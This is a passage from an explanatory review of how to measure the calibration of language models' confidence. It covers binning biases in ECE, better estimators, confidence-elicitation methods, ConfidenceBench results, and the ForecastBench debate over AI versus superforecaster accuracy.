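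A tiny change in the forecasts can change the ECE greatly. Suppose half of all events happen and a forecaster says 50% every time, which gives an ECE of zero. Now suppose the forecaster instead says 50.1% for the events that will happen and 49.9% for the rest. If there is a bin edge at 50%, the ECE rises to about 0.5, because every event in the upper bin happens and none in the lower bin does.

Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside a bin. A bin from 0.8 to 1.0 might hold 100 claims at 82%, of which 87 are true, and 100 claims at 98%, of which 93 are true. The mean stated probability and the observed frequency are both 90%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every stated probability in it is off by 5 points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. In their test of an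 image classifier, fifteen bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

With limited data, chance pushes ECE up. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster has ten cases in a bin at 0.8. The observed frequency will usually differ from 0.8, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.13. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the forecaster appears to be off by about 0.10 even though it has no calibration error. With a hundred cases in the bin, the average gap falls to about 0.03.

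In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Chance is about as likely to make a large true gap look smaller as larger, but it can only make a true gap of zero look larger. The bias also affects the choice of recalibration method. When Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three methods for each of ten image classifiers, the choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error only three times.

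A perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same 300 probabilities as Claude Opus 4.5 would, by chance, have an average ECE of about 0.06 and would rarely exceed 0.09. Claude Opus 4.5's ECE was 0.120, so the model was miscalibrated, but an ECE of 0.06 on this test would not have been evidence of miscalibration. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue in *T-Cal* that nobody should claim better calibration without a significance test of this kind, because small differences in ECE may be noise.

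Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer cases in each, which increases random error. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with sample size. Fifteen bins, the most common choice in machine learning, is therefore too many for some tests and too few for others.

### Better estimates

The debiased estimator subtracts the part of the gap that chance would be expected to produce. Meteorologists introduced it, and Kumar and colleagues showed that it needs far fewer cases than the usual estimate when there are many bins. It works with squared gaps. For a stated probability s with n cases and an observed frequency f, the contribution is

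(s − f)² − f(1 − f) / (n − 1)

The second term estimates how much random variation in f adds to the squared gap. If seven of ten claims rated 80% likely are true, the result is 0.010 − 0.023 = −0.013. A negative value means the gap is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. If seventy of a hundred are true, the result is 0.010 − 0.002 = 0.008, and most of the squared gap remains. The estimator averages these results across bins, weighting each bin by its number of cases. For the ten bins in the table, the correction lowers the root-mean-square gap from 0.140 to 0.112.

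Roelofs and colleagues propose another method, which uses equal-count bins and adds bins until one more would make the observed frequency fall from one bin to the next. In their simulations, this method did better than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated models but worse for perfectly calibrated ones. Equal-count bins were less biased than equal-width bins throughout.

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace bins with a moving average. To estimate the observed frequency at 0.7, they average all the outcomes, using a bell curve to give the most weight to those with forecasts near 0.7. The width of the curve matters as much as the number of bins does in an ordinary diagram, and their method sets it automatically, in proportion to the measured calibration error. The resulting measure, SmoothECE, changes only slightly when the forecasts change slightly. If SmoothECE is 0.05, moving the forecasts by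 no more than 0.05 on average could make them perfectly calibrated.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies SmoothECE to language models but fixes the width at 0.05 to make the results easier to compare with ordinary ECE. Fixing the width slightly weakens the mathematical guarantees. Smoothed estimates still need an interval, since a calibrated forecaster can get a positive SmoothECE by chance.

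Dimitriadis and colleagues fit the curve by isotonic regression, which assumes only that events given higher probabilities happen at least as often as events given lower ones. The procedure goes through the forecasts in order of stated probability. Wherever the observed frequency falls, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their combined frequency, repeating this until the frequency no longer falls anywhere. In the table, 21 of 29 questions resolved "yes" in the 0.6–0.7 bin, but only 13 of 24 did in the next one. The procedure would merge these bins into one step at 34 of 53, or 64%. Dimitriadis and colleagues start from the individual forecasts, so the data determine the bins and two analysts will draw the same diagram. The curve can also be used to correct a miscalibrated judge.

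The assumption is usually reasonable, but it would hide a real reversal, such as a model being right less often at 99% confidence than at 90%. Isotonic regression can also follow chance patterns in a small sample. Kängsepp and colleagues point out that ordinary binning has the same weakness, because it also amounts to fitting a curve to the test data. They suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, fitting the curve on part of the data and checking it on the rest.

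### When the answers clump on round numbers

Most of these methods come from work on weather models and image classifiers, which can output any probability between 0 and 1. Language models that write out their confidence use only a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used eight values on a whole dataset, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%.

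Equal-width bins work badly when a model's confidence scores cluster in a narrow range, because one or two bins hold most of the answers and many others are empty or nearly empty. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, so with ten bins its diagram is little more than a single point.

Round numbers also tend to fall exactly on the edges of bins. Kumar and colleagues put a value on an edge into the lower bin, and Kängsepp and colleagues put it into the upper one. Llama 4 Maverick output 90 on 36% of Dai and Wang's questions, so with ten bins, the choice of convention would move more than a third of its answers to a different bin. Equal-count bins don't solve the problem, because if half the answers are 95%, they must all go in the same bin.

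Plotting one point for each value the model gives, with the point's size showing the number of answers, works better than using bins. Errors at different values can't cancel out, and the debiased estimator applies directly. The points for the most common values rest on many answers, but the others rest on very few. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 17 values, and in 1,000 answers the 14 least common would share about 79, or fewer than six each on average. An analyst can measure how often that model is right when it gives a value of 100, but would need far more questions to measure the same for 60.

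Clumped confidence scores can also make a model look well calibrated. In *Measurement Validity*, verbalised confidence had the lowest ECE of the three signals partly because it stayed close to the base rate of 28%. In nine of the ten groups of questions, this confidence never went above 50% after recalibration. A histogram under the diagram would show this clumping, which the ECE alone does not reveal.

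### How many cases does a credible diagram need?

For a point at 0.8, the 95% interval extends about 25 percentage points either way with ten cases, 8 points with a hundred and 5 points with 250. Points near 0.5 need about 50% more cases for the same precision. A diagram with ten evenly filled bins therefore needs about 1,000 cases to place every point within 10 percentage points, and nearly 4,000 to place them within 5. Few sets of forecasting questions or expert-rated arguments are that large.

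Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in models that predict patients' risks. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows 100 simulated curves, each based on 100 hypothetical covid-19 patients. The curves scatter widely around the diagonal even though the predictions were calibrated by design. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

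A language model with 95% accuracy gives only about 100 wrong answers to 2,000 questions. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves that miscalibration becomes undetectable when a test is so small that it is expected to contain only about one error. This makes calibration harder to check in more accurate models. In Wang's tests, 23% of the comparisons between frontier models were indistinguishable from noise.

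Showing that one model is better calibrated than another can take hundreds of examples, even without a detailed diagram. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) drew random subsets of different sizes to find how many examples it takes to show reliably that a base model has a lower ECE than its instruction-tuned version. One comparison needed about 750 examples, or 7.7% of a set of 9,741, and smaller differences would need more.

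Rules of thumb for sample size ignore where the forecasts fall, and *External validation of clinical prediction models* found simulation more reliable. An analyst can collect a few dozen of a model's stated probabilities, simulate outcomes as if the model were calibrated, and increase the number of simulated cases until the consistency band is narrow enough to reveal an error large enough to matter.

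With only a few hundred cases, the signed gap is more informative than a ten-bin diagram. ffrench-Constant and colleagues had 200 questions. If these were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold 20, and the interval around a point at 0.8 would be about 18 percentage points either way. The signed gap uses all 200 questions, so for a model that is right 75% of the time, its interval is only about 6 percentage points either way.

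## How do you get a confidence out of a language model?

A reliability diagram needs a probability for every answer, but a language model does not normally give one. Researchers get these probabilities in four main ways, which need different kinds of access to the model and often give different probabilities for the same answer.

| Method | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability: read the probability that the model gave to its answer | The model's output probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide | Training as a chat assistant makes the probabilities too extreme |
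| Verbalised confidence: ask for a number | Text output only | Too high, and mostly a few round numbers |
| Agreement: ask several times and count how often the answers match | Text output only, but about ten times the computation | High when the model keeps making the same mistake |
| Probe: train a small classifier on the model's internal activations | The activations, and a set of answers already marked right or wrong | Poorly calibrated when new questions are easier or harder than the training ones |

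### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a short piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the model answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that these probabilities were well calibrated for the largest models it tested when the question listed the lettered options. In a related method, P(True), the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "true".

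Most people now use models that have been further trained to follow instructions, and this training makes their probabilities less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to compare six open-weight models before and after this training. The original models had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.04 and 0.10. In the normal chat format, the trained models were all more accurate but had ECEs between 0.11 and 0.42. The paper also tested the trained models without the chat format and found that the format caused only about a sixth of the increase.

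Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the answer is longer than a single letter. "1912" and "in the year 1912" mean the same thing, but the model gives each wording its own probability. *CLSGen* (2026) adds that token probabilities do not fully reflect a model's reasoning. A model that reasons for a page before answering may be nearly certain to write "B" because it has just concluded "B", even if its reasoning was wrong.

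In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested seven language model judges that reason about two responses and then pick the better one. For five of them, token probabilities distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones only about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.51.

### Asking for a number

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe early work on verbalised confidence. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained a model to write out probabilities that matched its accuracy well. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of instruction-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. In a study that first appeared the same year, Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually too high, perhaps because models imitate how people express certainty.

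Newer results cast doubt on the advantage that Tian and colleagues found. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a confidence in each of the four options separately, so only a quarter of the proposed answers were correct. Stated percentages had a higher ECE than P(True) for all six chat models, ranging from 0.41 to 0.71. A model that gave 100% to every option would have scored 0.75. Asking about every option is a harsher test than asking only about the answer the model chose, because it exposes any tendency to endorse whatever answer the model is shown.

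*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) looked only at answers the models had chosen. Across four models without a reasoning mode and two sets of questions, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. The models' stated percentages scored only 0.51 to 0.68.

After a model had answered and stated its confidence, Kumaran showed it the answer again and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated percentages predicted this choice much better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities.

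This could happen even if stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness and the model withheld answers below some threshold. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice but hardly predicted correctness. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that stated confidence contains information beyond token probabilities, and interpreted this as a sign of sophisticated self-evaluation. Kumaran's result suggests that much of this extra information is about whether the model will stand by its answer, which is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the answer is true.

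Models also give an answer higher confidence when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the model's previous turn or in the user's message. Stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, although the difference was only 1.5 points for the largest Llama model. Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

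Another remedy is to ask about rival answers too. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes DiNCo, which divides the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in that answer and its rivals. If a model gives 90% to one answer and 80% to another that contradicts it, the first falls to 0.9/1.7, or 53%. DiNCo then averages this figure with the agreement among repeated samples.

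Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only text output, on four models and four sets of questions. No method was always best, but those that compared several candidate answers or combined several signals generally did well. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence and that combining it with repeated sampling can help.

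### Agreement among repeated samples

A researcher can ask a model the same question several times and use the agreement among its answers as its confidence. If seven out of ten answers are the same, the confidence is 70%. The answers must be sampled with some randomness, which is set by a parameter called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same response every time, so agreement is close to 100% whatever the question. Radharapu and colleagues got the best calibration for most of their judges with ten samples at a temperature of 0.7.

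Open-ended questions require a way to decide which answers match. Semantic entropy, a widely used version of the method, groups answers by meaning, usually with the help of a second model, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. If seven of ten answers mean one thing and three mean another, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61, while ten matching answers give 0. Entropy is not a probability, so a researcher who wants to plot it on a reliability diagram must first convert it into one using questions with known answers.

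Agreement between a model's answers measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Agreement can also be too low as a measure of confidence when a model is usually right but varies its answers. In Radharapu and colleagues' tests on a benchmark of difficult judgements, confidence scores based on agreement were too high for the Llama judges and too low for the Qwen judges, so a correction fitted on one family would have made the other's scores worse.

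### Probes for model judges

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a single score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the same models' stated confidence was close to chance. The activations can therefore contain information about correctness that the stated confidence leaves out.

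Radharapu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model judge's verdict was right. They took the activations at the last token of the judge's response from a layer near the middle of the model. The training data were 4,000 verdicts, half on which of two responses was correct and half on which one people preferred. They fitted the probes to minimise the Brier score and clipped the outputs to between 0 and 1. They compared the probes with verbalised confidence and with two measures of agreement among ten samples.

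On new correctness questions from the same collection, the probes had ECEs of 0.02 to 0.08 for the six main judges, compared with 0.07 to 0.21 for verbalised confidence, and they beat all three alternatives for each judge. On human preferences, they were best for the Llama judges and about level with agreement for the Qwen judges. They also had the lowest ECE for all six judges on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark not used in training. A probe needs about a tenth of the computation of ten samples, but no less than verbalised confidence, which also takes one response.

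The probes did worse on RewardBench, where the judges were right 86% of the time on average. Verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than the probe there for all six judges. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probes are conservative, while overconfident statements happen to look well calibrated when most verdicts are right.

Their figures for one judge, J1 Llama 8B, support the second part of this explanation. On RewardBench it was right 84% of the time and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007, so it must have stated about 84% on average. On JudgeBench it was right 55% of the time, with an ECE of 0.263. If it was overconfident throughout, it stated about 81% on average there, almost the same as on RewardBench, even though its accuracy was 29 points lower. This suggests that its near-perfect calibration on RewardBench was mostly luck.

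But the probe was also miscalibrated for the same judge on RewardBench, with an ECE of 0.19. The judges were right less often on most of the probe's training data than on RewardBench, and the probe probably carried over that lower rate. For the Llama 70B judge, training the probe on the log score instead of the Brier score raised the ECE on the correctness questions from 0.04 to 0.15 but lowered it on RewardBench from 0.12 to 0.07. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable where false positives are harmful, as in medicine. But people would then have to check many verdicts that were right.

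The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts, while the alternatives used no labels. On JudgeBench, the probes were barely better than verbalised confidence at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. For the Llama 70B judge, both had an AUROC of 0.58. Most of the probes' gain was therefore in calibration, and using the same labels to correct the verbalised confidence might have achieved much of it.

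A probe needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models, and it may need retraining whenever the judge changes. It also matters where in the text the probe reads the activations. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tested a probe that reads them at the end of the question, before the model has answered. That probe had the best average rank of ten methods, but it gave every answer to a question the same confidence.

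### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues designed ConfidenceBench to test verbalised confidence on questions that no model could have seen in training. One of the authors wrote all 200 questions, and the team has kept them private. There are fifty of each of four kinds:

- Spatial reasoning: someone puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Where is the marble?
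- High-precision mathematics: multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round to the nearest integer.
- Word lookup: name the fifth word in the seventh chapter of the second Harry Potter novel.
- "Unknowable" facts, such as the colour of the Madrid kiosk.

Each model received every question three times. The prompt asked for a letter and a confidence, given as a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means a random guess among the four options. In the table, "unanswered" is the number of refusals and unreadable responses out of 600.

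| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 23 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 73 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 112 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 19 |
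| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0 |

The last five models did worse than the guessing baseline of 0.1875, though Claude Opus 4.1 did only slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.6 tied on Brier score with the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but had a lower smoothed calibration error (0.059 against 0.115). On ordinary expected calibration error (ECE), GPT-5 Standard was slightly better than both.

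GPT-5 Low, Standard and High are the same model with different settings for how much it reasons before answering. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was no better at the high setting (0.121). The evidence that some reasoning helps is modest, because there were only three runs and scores varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between them.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a more mixed effect in two models from early 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More reasoning improved calibration on graduate-level science questions and raised accuracy on them by about 11 points. On obscure factual questions, it barely raised accuracy and made the ECE worse. This makes sense, because a model can't work out a fact it never learned, but a longer argument may still make it more confident in its guess.

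The "unknowable" questions caused much of the measured miscalibration, because the better models guessed right far more often than the 25% they stated. The options must have contained clues to the answers. A model that states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 if it is right a quarter of the time, but 0.3125 if it is right half the time. Better guessing therefore made these models' scores worse, even though most users would welcome their low stated confidence.

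For the human baseline, a single volunteer answered all 200 questions in one session, with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.105. Their ECE of 0.053 was lower than any model's. ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that two models had better Brier scores, but the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between either model's own runs. Another person might have scored quite differently, and the time limit and internet access make the score partly a measure of how fast the volunteer could search. One person could match the best models under these conditions, but this result can't show how well calibrated people are in general.

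### Wording, scale and timing

The scale a model is asked to use affects the confidence it reports. Dai and Wang tried five scales, from 0–5 to 0–100. For all seven models they tested, confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2's score on their measure of efficiency rose only from 0.92 to 0.95, while weaker models gained more. A scale from 60 to 100 made every model worse, because the models kept giving numbers near the top.

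Radharapu and colleagues compared a 0–1 scale with a 0–100 scale. The wider scale clearly improved the calibration of their two small judges but made little difference to the large ones when the prompt also invited the judge to express doubt in its reasoning. That invitation helped three of the four judges on the 0–100 scale. The improvement may not be due to the invitation alone, because the prompts that included it also asked how likely the answer was to be correct, while the others asked how confident the judge was.

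The phrasing of the prompt may matter less for models that reason by default. Mei and colleagues asked four such models for an answer and a confidence, for step-by-step analysis, for a confidence at each step, or for several guesses with a confidence in each. Calibration was about the same with all four prompts. It changed more when a fresh copy of the model looked for flaws in the reasoning, which reduced overconfidence in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but increased it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

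Researchers can also ask for a confidence before the model tries the task, which helps them decide whether to use computation on it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, the model gave itself an average chance of 62% but solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. But its AUROC was 0.71, so someone with a limited budget would still have benefited from starting with the problems it rated highest. Conjectures are an extreme case because their difficulty is hard to judge before they are solved.

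### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some responses contain no usable answer or confidence, and researchers must either drop them or give them a score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues say they count each one as a random answer with 25% confidence. They argue that dropping them would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. But the sample sizes in their results table include only responses that contained an answer, so it is unclear which method produced the published scores.

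The choice matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which left 112 of its 600 questions unanswered. If the published figures exclude those questions, counting them as random guesses would raise its Brier score from 0.133 to about 0.143, level with GPT-5 Low, and cut its accuracy from 70.5% to about 62%.

Counting refusals as guesses has its own problems. The word-lookup questions had the most refusals, and most of those came from models declining to reproduce copyrighted text, so they are weak evidence of how sure the model was. The rule also helps poorly calibrated models. A refusal has an expected score of 0.1875, which is better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's average of 0.227, so that model could have improved its score by refusing more often. A paper can avoid most of this ambiguity by reporting the number of refusals and the score under both rules.

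Longer tasks also raise the question of whether to count technical failures against the model. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks models to estimate their chance of completing tasks in a computer terminal, and counts attempts that end in an error as failures. This is right for a user who only cares whether the task gets done, but it can make a model look overconfident about its abilities when the software around it crashed.

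Dropping unreadable answers would remove some kinds of question more than others. Mei and colleagues found that models followed the required format less often when they reasoned for longer, especially on science questions full of equations. When Dai and Wang used an unusual scale, from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the answers, depending on the model, were clearly outside the range. Moving an answer of 90 to the top of that scale would turn it into a claim of complete certainty, which may misrepresent the model's confidence.

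## How well calibrated are language models as forecasters?

The best AI forecasting systems of 2026 are about as accurate as expert human forecasters on the questions researchers used to compare them. Their calibration is much less clear, because the two main comparisons, ForecastBench and FutureEval, mostly report overall scores, which also depend on discrimination. In the most detailed separate measurement of calibration, the probabilities that models gave to events were too high on average.

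### Asking before the event

In a live forecasting test, every forecaster gives a probability before the event, and the organisers score it once the question resolves. The outcome can't leak into a model's training data because it hasn't happened when the model makes its forecast.

The drawback is that each question yields only a single yes or no, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one, as Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. If the true probability is 70%, the 70% forecast beats the 60% one by an average of 0.01 Brier points per question. It takes more than 300 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

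### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a live test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the test. In the first comparison, on 200 questions, the superforecasters clearly beat the best model.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the current design in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Every two weeks, the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, inflation rates and counts of riots. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are market questions from prediction platforms, such as whether a human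 will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

The main ranking is the tournament leaderboard, where developers may use any aids, including search tools and combinations of models. The prompts for market questions include the market's price from about ten days earlier, which some models copy. A new system appears on this leaderboard only after 50 days, because the institute found that it needs about that long to estimate accuracy reliably. Until then, a preliminary leaderboard shows the system's results on dataset questions only.

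The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered different questions. Raw Brier scores would favour whoever got the easier questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. For a market question on the tournament leaderboard, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price was 60%, a forecaster gave 70% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price.

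Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each squared error as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question, and finds the numbers that best fit all the results. Suppose forecaster A beats B by 0.05 on one question, and B beats C by 0.05 on another. The model then puts A 0.10 ahead of C, although A and C never answered the same question. Each link in the chain adds error. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so comparing them relied entirely on other language models.

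Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted these scores into a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The index is 100% for perfect forecasts and 50% for a forecaster who always says 50%. It differs from the share of forecasts that were on the right side of 50%. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't would be on the right side every time but have an index of 51%.

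The post first described the index as strictly proper, but Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim after readers objected. For a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The problem nearly disappears over hundreds of questions. The institute also takes the square root only after averaging, so the index gives the same ranking as the Brier score.

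A bigger problem for readers is that the index changes even when the forecasts don't. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructs the calculation for the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions. Their raw Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. The institute then adds the market's average Brier score across its whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The result, 0.0596, gives an index of 75.6. In April the pool's average was lower, about 0.056, and the same forecasts had an index of 80.3.

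This also affects how large a gap looks in percentage terms. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* compared the superforecasters' score of 0.039 on market questions with 0.059 for the best AI system and described the AI's error rate as about 50% larger. With August's average, the same forecasts would score about 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error rate about a third larger.

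### From a clear human lead to near parity

In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, better than the 0.101 of the best language model, GPT-4.5. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend linearly and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

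In March 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and the leading AI entries, a system from Cassi AI and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, scored 0.103. The projected date slipped to March 2027. Fitting the same straight line to the Brier Index instead gave May 2027, so the choice of scale alone moved the date by two months.

The gap closed sooner than either line implied. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

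A test with too little data can miss a real difference, so a high p-value does not prove equality. The evidence for parity is stronger for Cassi's system than for the others because its gap was smaller relative to the uncertainty.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. By August its index on these questions was 76.6, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. In Dominus's figures, the system's adjusted score was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). The lead of 0.0047 is small compared with the width of either interval, so it doesn't establish which is better. On dataset questions, AI systems had matched superforecasters by May, and 17 entries were above them on the preliminary leaderboard in July.

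### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied to the July announcement within about a week. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research from the original Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. According to an earlier post, they also answered many questions under severe time pressure. About eight people forecast each question, whereas the company normally uses at least 16.

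In its July post, the institute concedes that its comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have published any results from it.

Until it does, the parity result means that AI systems match the 2024 performance of superforecasters working mostly alone. Superforecasters working in teams would probably have done better, and today's superforecasters, who can use AI themselves, might too. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence that teams help is independent of the company.

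Good Judgment's second complaint is that dataset questions favour whoever can look up the most data, and that developers now know which sources the questions come from. The institute partly agrees, and says market questions are in some ways the better test because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are no different from dataset questions, and cites one about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus adds that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled.

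The comparison would also be skewed if the superforecasters' questions were ones on which it was especially easy or hard to beat the market. Dominus tested this by reweighting the results to match the overall mix of questions. The superforecasters' adjusted score improved by only 0.0006, so the difficulty adjustment seems to have handled this part of the comparison well.

A third objection is that, with so many AI systems entered, one could beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to a survey by the institute who expected this to happen eventually. By August 2026, 527 entries had answered at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus tested each entry against the market price and corrected for the number of tests. No entry was reliably better than the market, and 442 were reliably worse.

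Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market when tested individually without this correction. Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were in the comparison from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it topped the same leaderboard, so its score probably still includes some luck.

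In the same survey, which the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment stresses that many respondents who expected an early date also thought the milestone would mean little.

### FutureEval and head-to-head scores

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters (Pros) and the AI systems (bots) answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus reports that 173 bots forecast on 297 questions in Spring 2026, and that the Pros also answered 99 of them. A typical question asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

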